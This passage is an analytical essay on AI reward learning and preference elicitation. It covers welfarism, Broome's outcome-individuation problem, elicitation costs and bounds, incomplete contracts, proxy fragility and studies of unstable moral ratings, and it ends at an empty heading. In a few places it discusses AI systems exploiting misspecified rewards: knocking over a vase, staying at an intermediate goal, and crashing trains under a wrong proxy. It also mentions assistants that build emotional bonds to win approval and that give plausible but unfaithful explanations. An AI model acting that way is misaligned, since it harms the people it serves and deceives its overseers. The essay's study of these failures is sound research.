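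Welfarists such as Blackorby and colleagues reply that our horror of torture rests on beliefs about what it does to people, who suffer terribly at the time and for years afterwards. To accept the example, we have to suppose that torturing someone can make up for not eating, and that losing some food is as bad as being tortured. They also doubt that the effects would stop with two people. No reasonable government would pass a law that let one named person torture another, and a broader law would make bad behaviour much more common.

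In *Welfarism*, a direct reply to Sen, Ng (1981) gives the intuition a similar origin. Ng treats the ban on torture as a "non-basic" value judgement. It derives from concern for long-term welfare, and we keep it because applying it consistently prevents harm.

These answers explain why the example feels worse than its numbers, but they don't remove it. A later paper, *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (Ng, 1990), insists that ultimate moral principles must hold in every conceivable circumstance, so nobody may dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical. Ng uses this rule against believers in rights, but it applies just as well to welfarists who object that torture can't provide the same welfare as dinner. A welfarist who follows the rule has to accept that the torture, as described, is as good as the transfer.

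Blackorby and colleagues have another argument that doesn't depend on the facts about torture. Suppose the utilities in the last column were 71 and 81. Anyone who still preferred the transfer of food would be choosing an option that is worse for both people. To a welfarist, this is a serious objection to the principle behind that choice. Sen's supporters can answer that the choice is still right when the extra point of utility comes from cruelty.

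A compromise is to count the sadist's pleasure but give it less weight. According to Vallentyne, ignoring welfare that comes from malicious attitudes means ignoring things that people really care about, but taking it at face value seems to give it too much influence. To give the pleasure less weight, someone must know where it came from, and a utility of 70 doesn't contain that information.

Perhaps the best welfarist answer is that the welfare numbers already include everything important, or should. Ng takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Larry Temkin that the value of a population can depend on how it came about, for instance by adding people to the better-off group. Ng replies that if the worse-off feel worse when they see the newcomers, their welfare is lower and the outcome is a different one. Any outcome we compare must already include all such effects.

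This is a welfarist version of the incompleteness reply. It implies that if deception makes Bob's life go worse, the number for his life as a believer should be lower. Blackorby and colleagues favour accounts of well-being that could support this result. One, by the philosopher James Griffin, lists the elements of a good life, including health, autonomy and understanding as well as enjoyment. On such a list, Diana gains in health and Bob loses in understanding, so their numbers would probably no longer match.

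But Bob the believer would still report 100. The lower number comes from whoever drew up the list and decided how much understanding is worth. It may well be a better number for the system to use, but the developers did not elicit it from Bob.

### Broome on describing outcomes

If the designers may always add detail, they also need to know when to stop. John Broome raised this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with an imaginary man called Maurice. As Mamou recounts the case, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but when offered a choice between home and mountaineering, he picks mountaineering. His preferences run in a circle, which breaks transitivity, the rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C.

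Maurice has a defence. If he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, he would look like a coward, and no such shame attaches to skipping Rome. So "staying at home" is really two outcomes. He ranks them like this:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Splitting the outcomes removes the circle, but we can do the same for any set of circular preferences. If every split is allowed, nobody can ever violate transitivity, so it no longer constrains preferences. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

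Broome offers two ways to limit the splitting. Under the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the second, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires us to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Either way, Maurice's defence succeeds only if looking like a coward is a good enough reason to treat the two stays at home differently.

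Broome used this against the view, which goes back to David Hume, that any preferences are rational if they are consistent with each other. That view gives no grounds for saying that some differences are not worth caring about. In a passage from *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that a moderate follower of Hume must either become extreme or stop being a follower.

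James Dreier thinks the judgement can come from the person. He proposed asking Maurice whether he would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, because "home instead of Rome" exists only when Rome is the alternative. But if he says yes, that shows he really cares about the comparison, and his preferences are consistent. In terms of the incompleteness reply, Dreier is appealing to further evaluations by the person.

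Mamou objects that the test gives wrong results in both directions. Mauricette makes the same circular choices as Maurice, but because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story implies that she would pass Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as his. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she does pass the test, and passing doesn't seem to be what justifies her choices. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description that captures what is relevant to the person, and that we would need a separate theory to determine whether the description is legitimate.

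The same problem affects Bob and Diana. Someone who wants the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana can point to deception and health. But someone who wants the reverse can point out that conspiracy theories would give Bob a new circle of friends and that Diana has had a long day. With enough detail, any pair of verdicts is consistent. A full description of the two cases would even include their names, which nobody thinks should affect what the system does. To use the description, the designers need something like Broome's restriction to decide which differences justify different treatment. The comparison is imperfect because Broome is asking what Maurice may rationally prefer, while the designers are asking what they may do to somebody else, which if anything gives them more to justify.

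### Settling the question and eliciting the answer

According to the incompleteness reply, complete information would settle what the system should do, and developers can obtain this information from the person as rewards. Much of the reply's appeal comes from the first claim.

The case for the first claim is good if "information" includes principles about which facts matter and how much. If there is a right answer for Bob and another for Diana, something about their situations must make those answers right. A description that included those features and the principles that make them matter would yield both answers. The case is much weaker if "information" means only facts and people's evaluations. We can know that the stories are false, that Bob would come to love them and that he now dreads coming to love them, and still have to decide how much his later contentment counts.

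The second claim may be false even if the first is true. Bob the believer can't report that he has been deceived, because he doesn't know it. If Sen is right about torture, some of what matters isn't a fact about anyone's utility, so perfect measurements of utility would miss it.

Carroll and colleagues address the second claim. They say that in practice it will be very hard to include all the normatively relevant information and to elicit it from people, especially as rewards. They do not say that a complete description would fail to distinguish Bob from Diana. Whether the practical difficulty is temporary or permanent depends on how much there is to ask about and how much of it anyone could list in advance.

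## Can everything relevant be listed and asked about?

The practical objection to elicitation is that there may be too many questions to ask, and nobody may know which ones to ask. Better methods can reduce the number of questions, but they can't supply one that nobody has thought of.

### Counting the questions

Suppose that twenty yes-or-no considerations bear on whether a system should influence someone, such as whether the material is true, whether the person asked for it, whether they would lose friends over it and whether they are tired. These can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If Bob rated one combination every ten seconds for eight hours a day, he would need about a year to rate them all. With thirty considerations, he would need more than a thousand years. The developers would then have to collect the same ratings from Bob the believer.

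Designers can avoid most of this work by assuming that the considerations simply add up:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each x is 1 if the consideration holds and 0 if it doesn't. Apart from the starting value w₀, the designers have to learn only twenty weights. If they allow pairs of considerations to interact, they need another weight for each of the 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

| What the designers assume | Weights to learn |
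|---|---|
| Considerations add up | 20 |
| Pairs can also interact | 210 |
| Groups of three can also interact | 1,350 |
| Nothing | more than a million |

The shortcut of adding up considerations is itself a normative assumption, because it implies that deception is equally bad with or without the deceived person's agreement. Suppose that deceiving someone counts for −50 and having their agreement counts for 10. A magic show then scores −40, because the magician deceives an audience that has agreed to it. Most people would say that the agreement removes the objection to the deception, but an additive score can't express this.

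Designers can test the assumption by asking extra questions about a random sample of combinations. Any two considerations hold together in a quarter of all combinations, so even a small sample should reveal a strong interaction between them. But an exception that depends on all twenty considerations appears in only one combination, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of including it.

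### Nayebi's bounds

A better method might need far fewer questions than rating combinations one by one, so showing that elicitation is infeasible requires a limit that applies to every method. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, looked for such limits by treating alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. The revised model, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), has M objectives and N agents, some human and some AI. Each objective assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every state in a task space of size D.

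The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages about how well they expect each objective to turn out, and update their beliefs after each message. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two agents' expectations differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

The assumptions are generous. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and report honestly, and their messages arrive intact. Nayebi's reasoning is that if agreement is expensive even here, it will be no cheaper for real people and machines. The two main results, ignoring constant factors, are:

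- **Upper bound:** the agents can always reach agreement within about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.
- **Lower bound:** for some problems, every possible method needs at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits.

The upper bound grows with the size of the task space. Each yes-or-no consideration added to the description of a state doubles D, and so doubles its first term. The lower bound does not contain D, but it grows with the number of objectives and, through N², with the number of pairs of agents. Going from 20 to 21 objectives raises it by 5%.

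The lower bound alone doesn't establish Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. With twenty objectives, two agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 530 bits, which is manageable. The total becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every state needs its own, but whether human values are like that is a separate question. The upper bound doesn't show that elicitation is infeasible either, since it guarantees that agreement is possible within that bound.

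Two further results are more worrying. If the agents start from different beliefs, build a shared starting point by a standard method, and learn only a little from each message, the lower bound also depends on D. And if agents have to learn about one another by drawing samples, Nayebi constructs a case with one rare "needle in a haystack" where the number of samples needed is exponential in D. This is a more severe version of the exception that a sample of 1,000 would miss. Nayebi advises agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating on the states where mistakes are dangerous.

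None of these bounds measures the difficulty of normative ambiguity. In the model, all agents use the same objectives, but tired Diana and energised Diana disagree even when they know the same facts. The designers could represent this by giving each Diana her own objective. The agents might then agree perfectly on how each Diana rates the nudge and still not know which Diana to follow.

### Asking only what could change the decision

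Designers rarely need every answer. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) proposes asking only questions whose answers could affect which policy is best. The method starts with an upper and lower limit on each reward. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy, and the method picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret within those limits.

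Suppose the developers know only that Bob, as he is now, would assign a reward between 5 and 15 to being left alone and between −150 and 20 to seeing conspiracy theories. For a single step, the worst-case regret is 20 − 5 = 15 for leaving him alone and 15 − (−150) = 165 for showing him the material, so the method leaves him alone for now. It then asks about the reward that is both uncertain and relevant to the choice, halving its range by asking Bob whether seeing the material is worth at least −65 to him. Bob says no. Leaving him alone is now certain to be best, so the developers can stop asking, even though they still don't know whether his reward for seeing the material is −66 or −150.

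In tests on small random problems with 50 unknown rewards, Regan and Boutilier found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average. About two-thirds of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained, because it made no difference to the decision. They also tested the method on dividing computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. They asked about only 12% of these, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions.

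This is a good answer to anyone who thinks elicitation must cover everything. But the method takes for granted a complete list of states and actions, knowledge of what each action leads to, and a single reward function that the answers gradually reveal. Bob has two reward functions, and the developers already know both. Suppose they treated his two selves as two guesses about one true reward function (which Regan and Boutilier do not suggest). Over three steps, the regrets would be:

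| Times the system shows Bob conspiracies | Regret by Bob as he is now | Regret by Bob the believer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 110 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 220 | 200 | 220 |
| 3 | 330 | 0 | 330 |

The method would show him conspiracy theories twice. It would also nudge Diana twice, since her numbers are the same. Asking more questions would not change this, because nothing in the table is uncertain.

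Regan and Boutilier also warn that people may confuse the immediate reward of a step with its long-term value. Someone might rate being at the gym highly because it leads to being fit. They do not address this problem, but it can be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward gives even a small value to the intermediate goal itself, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying there forever. A few well-chosen questions will not help if people report long-term value when developers ask about immediate reward.

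### Building the list from objectives

Regan and Boutilier start with a list of things to ask about. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) also try to produce the list, using a three-step process that starts from a description of the task in ordinary language.

1. The designers list the task's objectives and ask why each one matters, until they reach objectives that matter for their own sake. For a driving task, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to saving time. The designers then choose something measurable to stand for each objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.
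2. They remove redundant measurements. If they know what causes what, an algorithm can find the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for all the others.
3. They learn the weights by asking someone to compare pairs of imaginary outcomes. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining possibilities.

The number of comparisons grows as n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ increases with the precision required. For twenty weights between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 220, so the designers would need on the order of hundreds of comparisons instead of a million ratings.

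The savings depend on assumptions that are reasonable for driving but less so for Bob. The reward has to be a weighted sum, so the magic show remains a problem unless the designers add "deceived without consent" as a separate term. Someone must know the causal relationships. Every objective must also have a measurable stand-in. Shi and Knox suggest breaking an objective that lacks one into more concrete parts or redefining it, but it is hard to think of a number of seconds or dollars that could stand for Bob's independence of mind.

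Shi and Knox also guarantee that the answers they collect will never conflict, because each new comparison is one that the earlier answers leave open. This makes the process efficient, but it also means that the process would not detect a change of mind. If Bob became a believer halfway through, his later answers would narrow down whatever his earlier answers had left open, and the resulting weights would be consistent but might not represent what he valued either before or after the change.

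Asking why something matters is still a good way to extend a list. Bob might first say that he doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and, when asked why, eventually say that he doesn't want anyone to lie to him. The second answer covers many cases he hasn't thought of. But the process starts by listing the task's objectives exhaustively, and no later step can reveal that the list was too short.

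### Incomplete contracts

People who write contracts have the same problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long held that such contracts are usually impossible to write. The parties can't foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some circumstances are also impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court.

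Even a contract that looks complete usually leaves things out. In one of their examples, a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten, but the contract mentions neither case.

Their main example for AI, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. Its designers train it in an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, since law and custom fill the gap in the contract. The designers could have asked people how much they value vases, and would have got a clear answer, but they didn't ask because there was no vase in the room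 during training.

Missing a consideration is a different problem from having too many questions. Regan and Boutilier's method can skip a question when it can calculate, from limits on the answers, that no possible answer would change the decision. It can't do that for a consideration that isn't on the list. The designers could add a general question, such as "Is there anything else that would change your mind?", but people can mention only what they have thought of.

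A longer list doesn't always produce better behaviour either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, Diana's trainer can count workouts more easily than measure how pestered she feels. If its designers add a precise reward for workouts and nothing for the rest, it may become a worse trainer than with a vaguer reward.

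### Do undescribed circumstances matter?

Some economists have questioned whether unforeseen circumstances are such an obstacle. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties who can't describe the future can often do as well as if they could, as long as they can forecast their possible gains and losses and how likely these are.

Suppose a buyer wants a device that nobody has invented yet. Neither the buyer nor the seller can describe it, but both expect that it will be worth either 100 or 50 to the buyer and will cost the seller either 30 or 60 to make. They can agree now on terms for each combination of value and cost. Once the device exists, they describe it and report its actual value and cost. Since each knows the other's true figure by then, the contract can include challenges and penalties that make truthful reporting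 the best choice for both.

If this worked for AI systems, developers would not have to foresee vases or new kinds of conspiracy theory. It would be enough for people to forecast how much they might gain or lose, and to report the amount when the time came. But the result needs several conditions:

- The parties can attach probabilities to their future payoffs, even if they can foresee nothing else.
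- They are highly rational, and each learns the other's payoffs once the circumstances arise.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate. If they can't, the result still holds if they are averse to risk.

This theory fits Bob's case poorly. In it, a buyer has one payoff in each circumstance, but Bob has two evaluations of the same event, and the contract would need to specify which is his payoff. The system can also influence the number he later reports. A penalty for dishonesty would not help, because Bob the believer would be reporting honestly.

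Using the result to defend elicitation raises a deeper problem. The parties can do without descriptions because the contract depends only on payoffs, but a rule of that kind must treat Bob's case and Diana's the same. So the result shows that undescribed facts need not matter if payoffs capture everything important, but that condition is the point in dispute.

### The cost of leaving something out

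In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave an early reason to think that omissions can have large effects. They modelled human value as depending on a list of attributes, and a system as maximising a proxy, a stand-in for human value that leaves some attributes out. When attributes compete for limited resources, the system has an incentive to keep sacrificing those the proxy leaves out. They found conditions under which every proxy that omits even one attribute leads to catastrophe.

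Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* whether including every attribute would be enough. They call a proxy catastrophic if maximising it with ever greater power drives human value to its lowest possible level.

Their simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a value from 0 to 1. If people regard no state as perfect, a proxy wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. They illustrate this with a railway junction where a system controls two switches. People give 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. If a proxy matches the first three values exactly but gives the crash a 1, a system that maximises it will crash the trains. Similarly, with the twenty considerations, developers could value 1,048,575 combinations correctly and the system could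 still choose the worst one.

In another model by Cross and colleagues, the proxy includes every attribute people care about, and more of any attribute always raises its score. The proxy can be wrong only about the trade-offs between attributes. They prove that such a proxy can lead to any outcome on the Pareto frontier, where improving one attribute would require giving up some of another. The damage can therefore be as great as in the worst outcome on that frontier.

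An invented example for Bob shows how this happens. Suppose he cares about how accurate his beliefs are and how much company he has. His true score is 2 × accuracy + company, but the developers learn accuracy + 2 × company. The system has three options:

| Accuracy | Company | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The system picks the last option, which is the worst by Bob's true score. The developers listed everything he cares about and got only the weights wrong.

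These results show what can happen, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't establish how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy, and that some of the proxies they construct are unnatural. The results also assume a system with unlimited power to reach whatever scores highest. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting this power, for instance with a "quantilizer", which chooses from among the top-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one.

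The result about trade-offs also doesn't rule out careful elicitation. It requires only that the proxy go up with each attribute, and comparisons like those Shi and Knox propose would establish much more than that. Suppose the true score is a weighted sum of twenty terms between 0 and 1, and the developers know each weight to within 0.01. Then each option's total is off by at most 0.2, and the system's choice is at most 0.4 worse than the best. So when the list is complete and the form of the score is right, small errors in the weights have small effects. This guarantee doesn't extend to an attribute missing from the list, because nothing limits how much it matters.

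### Can a fixed list stay adequate?

Even a list that is complete today may become incomplete. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed description of human values will stay adequate for an increasingly capable and autonomous AI system, partly because the system changes the world the description was written for. Spizzirri calls this the extended frame problem, after the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a system can tell which facts are relevant to what it is doing.

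One example concerns consent. Designers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before it does anything important. The assistant becomes part of the user's life and builds an emotional bond, partly because trusting users are easier to help. The user now approves things they would have refused without the bond, so their explicit approval no longer shows that they are deciding freely. Spizzirri holds that the designers could not have recorded the distinction between explicit approval and free choice, because it did not exist when they wrote the rule. Another example is transparency, which at first means giving clear explanations. Once a system can invent convincing explanations that don't match its actual reasoning, an explanation can be clear without being honest.

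The examples show that a rule can stop protecting what it was meant to protect, but not that the failure was unforeseeable. People have long known that trust can be abused to obtain consent and that a convincing excuse can be false, so a careful designer could have asked about both. But designers seem unable to tell in advance which distinctions, among the countless ones people can draw, a new technology will make important. This is reason to doubt any list that someone declares finished, though it doesn't show that every such list will fail badly. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a system with a limited task and outside monitoring. An elicited reward function might work well for a thermostat or a route planner, but much less well for a companion that talks to Bob every day.

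Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more when they renegotiate. Developers can likewise keep updating the list by releasing a system, watching for surprises and asking new questions. Spizzirri agrees that this is the right direction but objects that current methods only replace one fixed target with another, which the system then maximises until the next update. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, develop continuously through its interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

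Frequent updates would have caught the problem with the vase. The owner's opinion of broken vases is the same before and after the accident, so the developers can ask about it late and still get the right answer. But if they first think to ask Bob about conspiracy theories after the system has shown him some, he may already believe them and say that nothing went wrong. A system that continuously developed its values by talking to Bob would have the same problem at every step, because it would be changing him while learning from him.

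## Do people's answers show what they value or the state they are in?

Suppose the developers ask Bob a complete list of questions before any AI system has influenced him. His answers will still depend on whether he is hungry, tired, tempted or misinformed, as well as on his preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing reward learning methods do not separate these influences from preferences, so the reward they learn reflects both.

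A method that infers people's values from their behavior may mistake a lapse or an error for a preference. It may infer from clicks that people prefer clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. If someone vows not to eat a donut and then eats one, it may infer that they simply like donuts. If people rate flattering answers highly, it may infer that they want chatbots to flatter them. The Boltzmann rationality model of human choice allows for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones caused by temptation or a poor grasp of chess.

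This is why Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state and not a set of preferences. They think admitting that the method has picked up something other than preferences is more honest than saying that someone who has just eaten has a momentary preference against food.

### Choosing what to filter out

The obvious remedy is to remove the influences that don't belong, but developers must first decide which ones those are. Suppose that Alice's assistant orders her food, and that she rates two options at different times of day (the numbers are invented):

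| | Lunch | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at noon, hungry | 9 | 7 |
| Alice at two o'clock, full | −5 | −4 |

If the developers treat hunger as a distortion and use only the ratings Alice gives when full, the assistant will never order her lunch. If they accept the hungry ratings, it will order the donut as well, although she asked it to help her eat well. To get lunch without the donut, they have to treat her hunger as a good reason to eat lunch but a temptation to eat the donut. Her hunger is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from a judgement about how she should eat, or about whether her resolution matters more than her appetite. The developers could leave that judgement to Alice, but her answer may depend on whether they ask before or after lunch.

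So hunger poses the same problem as belief. Carroll and colleagues say that developers can't model beliefs separately from preferences without making normative decisions, and that people disagree heatedly about where preferences end and where values, beliefs and bodily urges begin. Hardly anyone would object to discarding an answer from someone who misread the question, but developers can't justify a filter for hunger or tiredness with data alone.

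### How often people change their answers

How much this matters in practice depends partly on how much people's answers vary. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this variation by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants read about two imaginary patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions listed features such as the years of life each patient would gain and the number of people who depended on them. Participants did this in up to ten sessions over two weeks, making 60 choices in each. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

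The researchers recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for their second, but the results cover only the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated a person's stability, which is how often the person made their own more frequent choice. In the second study, average stability was about 99% or higher for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for three pairs that divided people.

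Boerstler and colleagues summarise the rate at which people changed their answers on controversial cases as around 10 to 18%, but the four cases that divided participants, three in the second study and one in the first, range from 10% to 14%. These rates are higher than they may sound, because the maximum is 50%, which is roughly the rate someone would reach by tossing a coin. Consistency also varied widely between people. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answers every time to all six pairs, while a few split their answers to a controversial pair evenly.

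Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, because on controversial pairs participants took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. For one pair, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. The closeness of the decision was a better predictor. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the less stable the person's answers were.

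This allows a harmless explanation. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their views. Boerstler and colleagues accept this, but point out that the patients would not be indifferent to the choice.

Unstable answers to close calls are a particular problem for efficient elicitation. Methods like Shi and Knox's ask fewer questions by choosing informative comparisons, and close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one thing off against another. So the most useful questions may be the ones people answer least reliably. If a method treats each answer as final, one unreliable answer could permanently rule out the correct weights.

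Boerstler and colleagues also looked beyond the repeated pairs. They trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, and then checked how often the models agreed about every possible pair of patients. In the second study:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Different people | 73.4% |
| One person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| An artificial participant who always follows the same rule | 88.6% |

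The last row shows that some disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers, since even perfect consistency produces less than 90% agreement. But real people were much less consistent, and agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with strangers. The samples were small and mostly American, and the answers didn't decide who received a kidney, so doctors or patients might behave differently.

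### Moral change or noise

When a person's answers to the same question vary, the answers alone don't show why. Suppose Bob sees the same pair of patients 20 times over two weeks and picks patient A 17 times. If his three other answers are scattered across the two weeks, he may have a weak preference for A. If they are his last three, he may have changed his mind. A learning method that ignores the order of his answers will produce the same result in both cases.

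*Moral Change or Noise?*, by several of the same researchers, looked for such patterns in a larger group. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models of the same person also agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, although this correlation was weak (−0.12).

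The researchers then divided people into four groups by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on the features they cared about most |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but began with more complex models |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many features in much the same way |
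| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They changed how much weight they gave to different features |

Because the researchers split people at the median, about half would count as unstable on each measure however steady the whole group was. The patterns over time are more informative but have more than one explanation. People who came to rely on fewer features may have become tired and stopped reading the full descriptions, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Only the second would be a reason to follow their later answers, but both would lead to the same choices. The researchers conclude that even choices collected over a long period are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

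Some evidence suggests that the changes were not all random. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the least stable group grew with time in three of four tests. If these people had only been wavering randomly around fixed preferences, the model would have been equally inaccurate at every later date. The growth in errors suggests that something about them was drifting, though it could have been their effort rather than their values.

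### Ratings without preferences

The kidney studies used survey questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at two datasets of ratings that people gave to AI systems' answers or to the prompts that users might send. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's preferences without first checking that the ratings express preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of response:

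- **Non-attitudes:** the person has no opinion but answers because someone asked.
- **Constructed preferences:** the person forms an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.
- **Measurement artefacts:** the rating reflects a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task.
- **Genuine preferences:** the person has an attitude that holds up across occasions and wordings.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. Psychologists later showed that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

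In the first dataset, PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both on a 100-point scale. In about 20% of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 inconsistencies between ratings of exactly identical exchanges, 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

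The researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, so these figures don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on their view of the content. They counted changing ratings of a greeting as non-attitudes because they thought a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers counted this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. So their finding that all inconsistencies about generic content were non-attitudes follows largely from how they defined the term.

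The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme example, someone rated one request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0.

More important for developers, people who rated more consistently than the median also gave higher harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since someone who gives nearly everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't establish that the new verdicts are better, and they leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model. But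 a developer who applied it as routine data cleaning would be siding with the stricter raters on those prompts.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that ratings mean what developers think they mean. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each can rate consistently. Their disagreement will look like a difference in values, although they were answering different questions.

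### Preferences that depend on the question

If people form some preferences while answering, asking for their reasons can change what they prefer. This happened in the kidney allocation interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Two did so about a patient's dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had dismissed the hours a patient would be able to work, but then found them important in a particular comparison, "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

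These changes may well be improvements, because the participants noticed considerations they had overlooked. But they complicate the idea that elicitation retrieves opinions people already hold, because the opinion at the end of the interview is partly a product of the interview. A different interviewer might have led the same person to a different opinion.

The wording of a question can also change people's answers when their goals stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people a simple driving game in which each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. The participants then compared short paths. There are at least two sensible ways to do this:

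- **Partial return** adds up the points earned along the path.
- **Regret** measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

Suppose one path goes three steps away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1, while another goes three steps towards the goal, for a total of −3. By partial return the coin path is better. But it leaves the vehicle six steps further from the goal, so by regret it is worse. The researchers tried several ways of steering people towards one method or the other:

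| Intervention | People per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Show each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift towards either method |
| Train people to use the method | 10 | Clear shift towards either method |
| Train them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Clear shift towards partial return only |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift, significant for partial return only |

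In the last experiment, one group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people, so the experiment is weak evidence about how wording affects answers. In another experiment with random teleportation, a question meant to steer people towards a third method significantly shifted their answers towards regret instead, so the effects of wording may also be hard to predict.

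Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful. If an algorithm assumes that people compare paths by partial return, it will learn more accurately from people who do. Most of their interventions improved the learned rewards, but they could check this only because they had set the game's scoring themselves. If a change of wording changes Bob's answer about conspiracy theories, researchers have no known scoring against which to check which wording brought out what he values.

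### Treating means as ends

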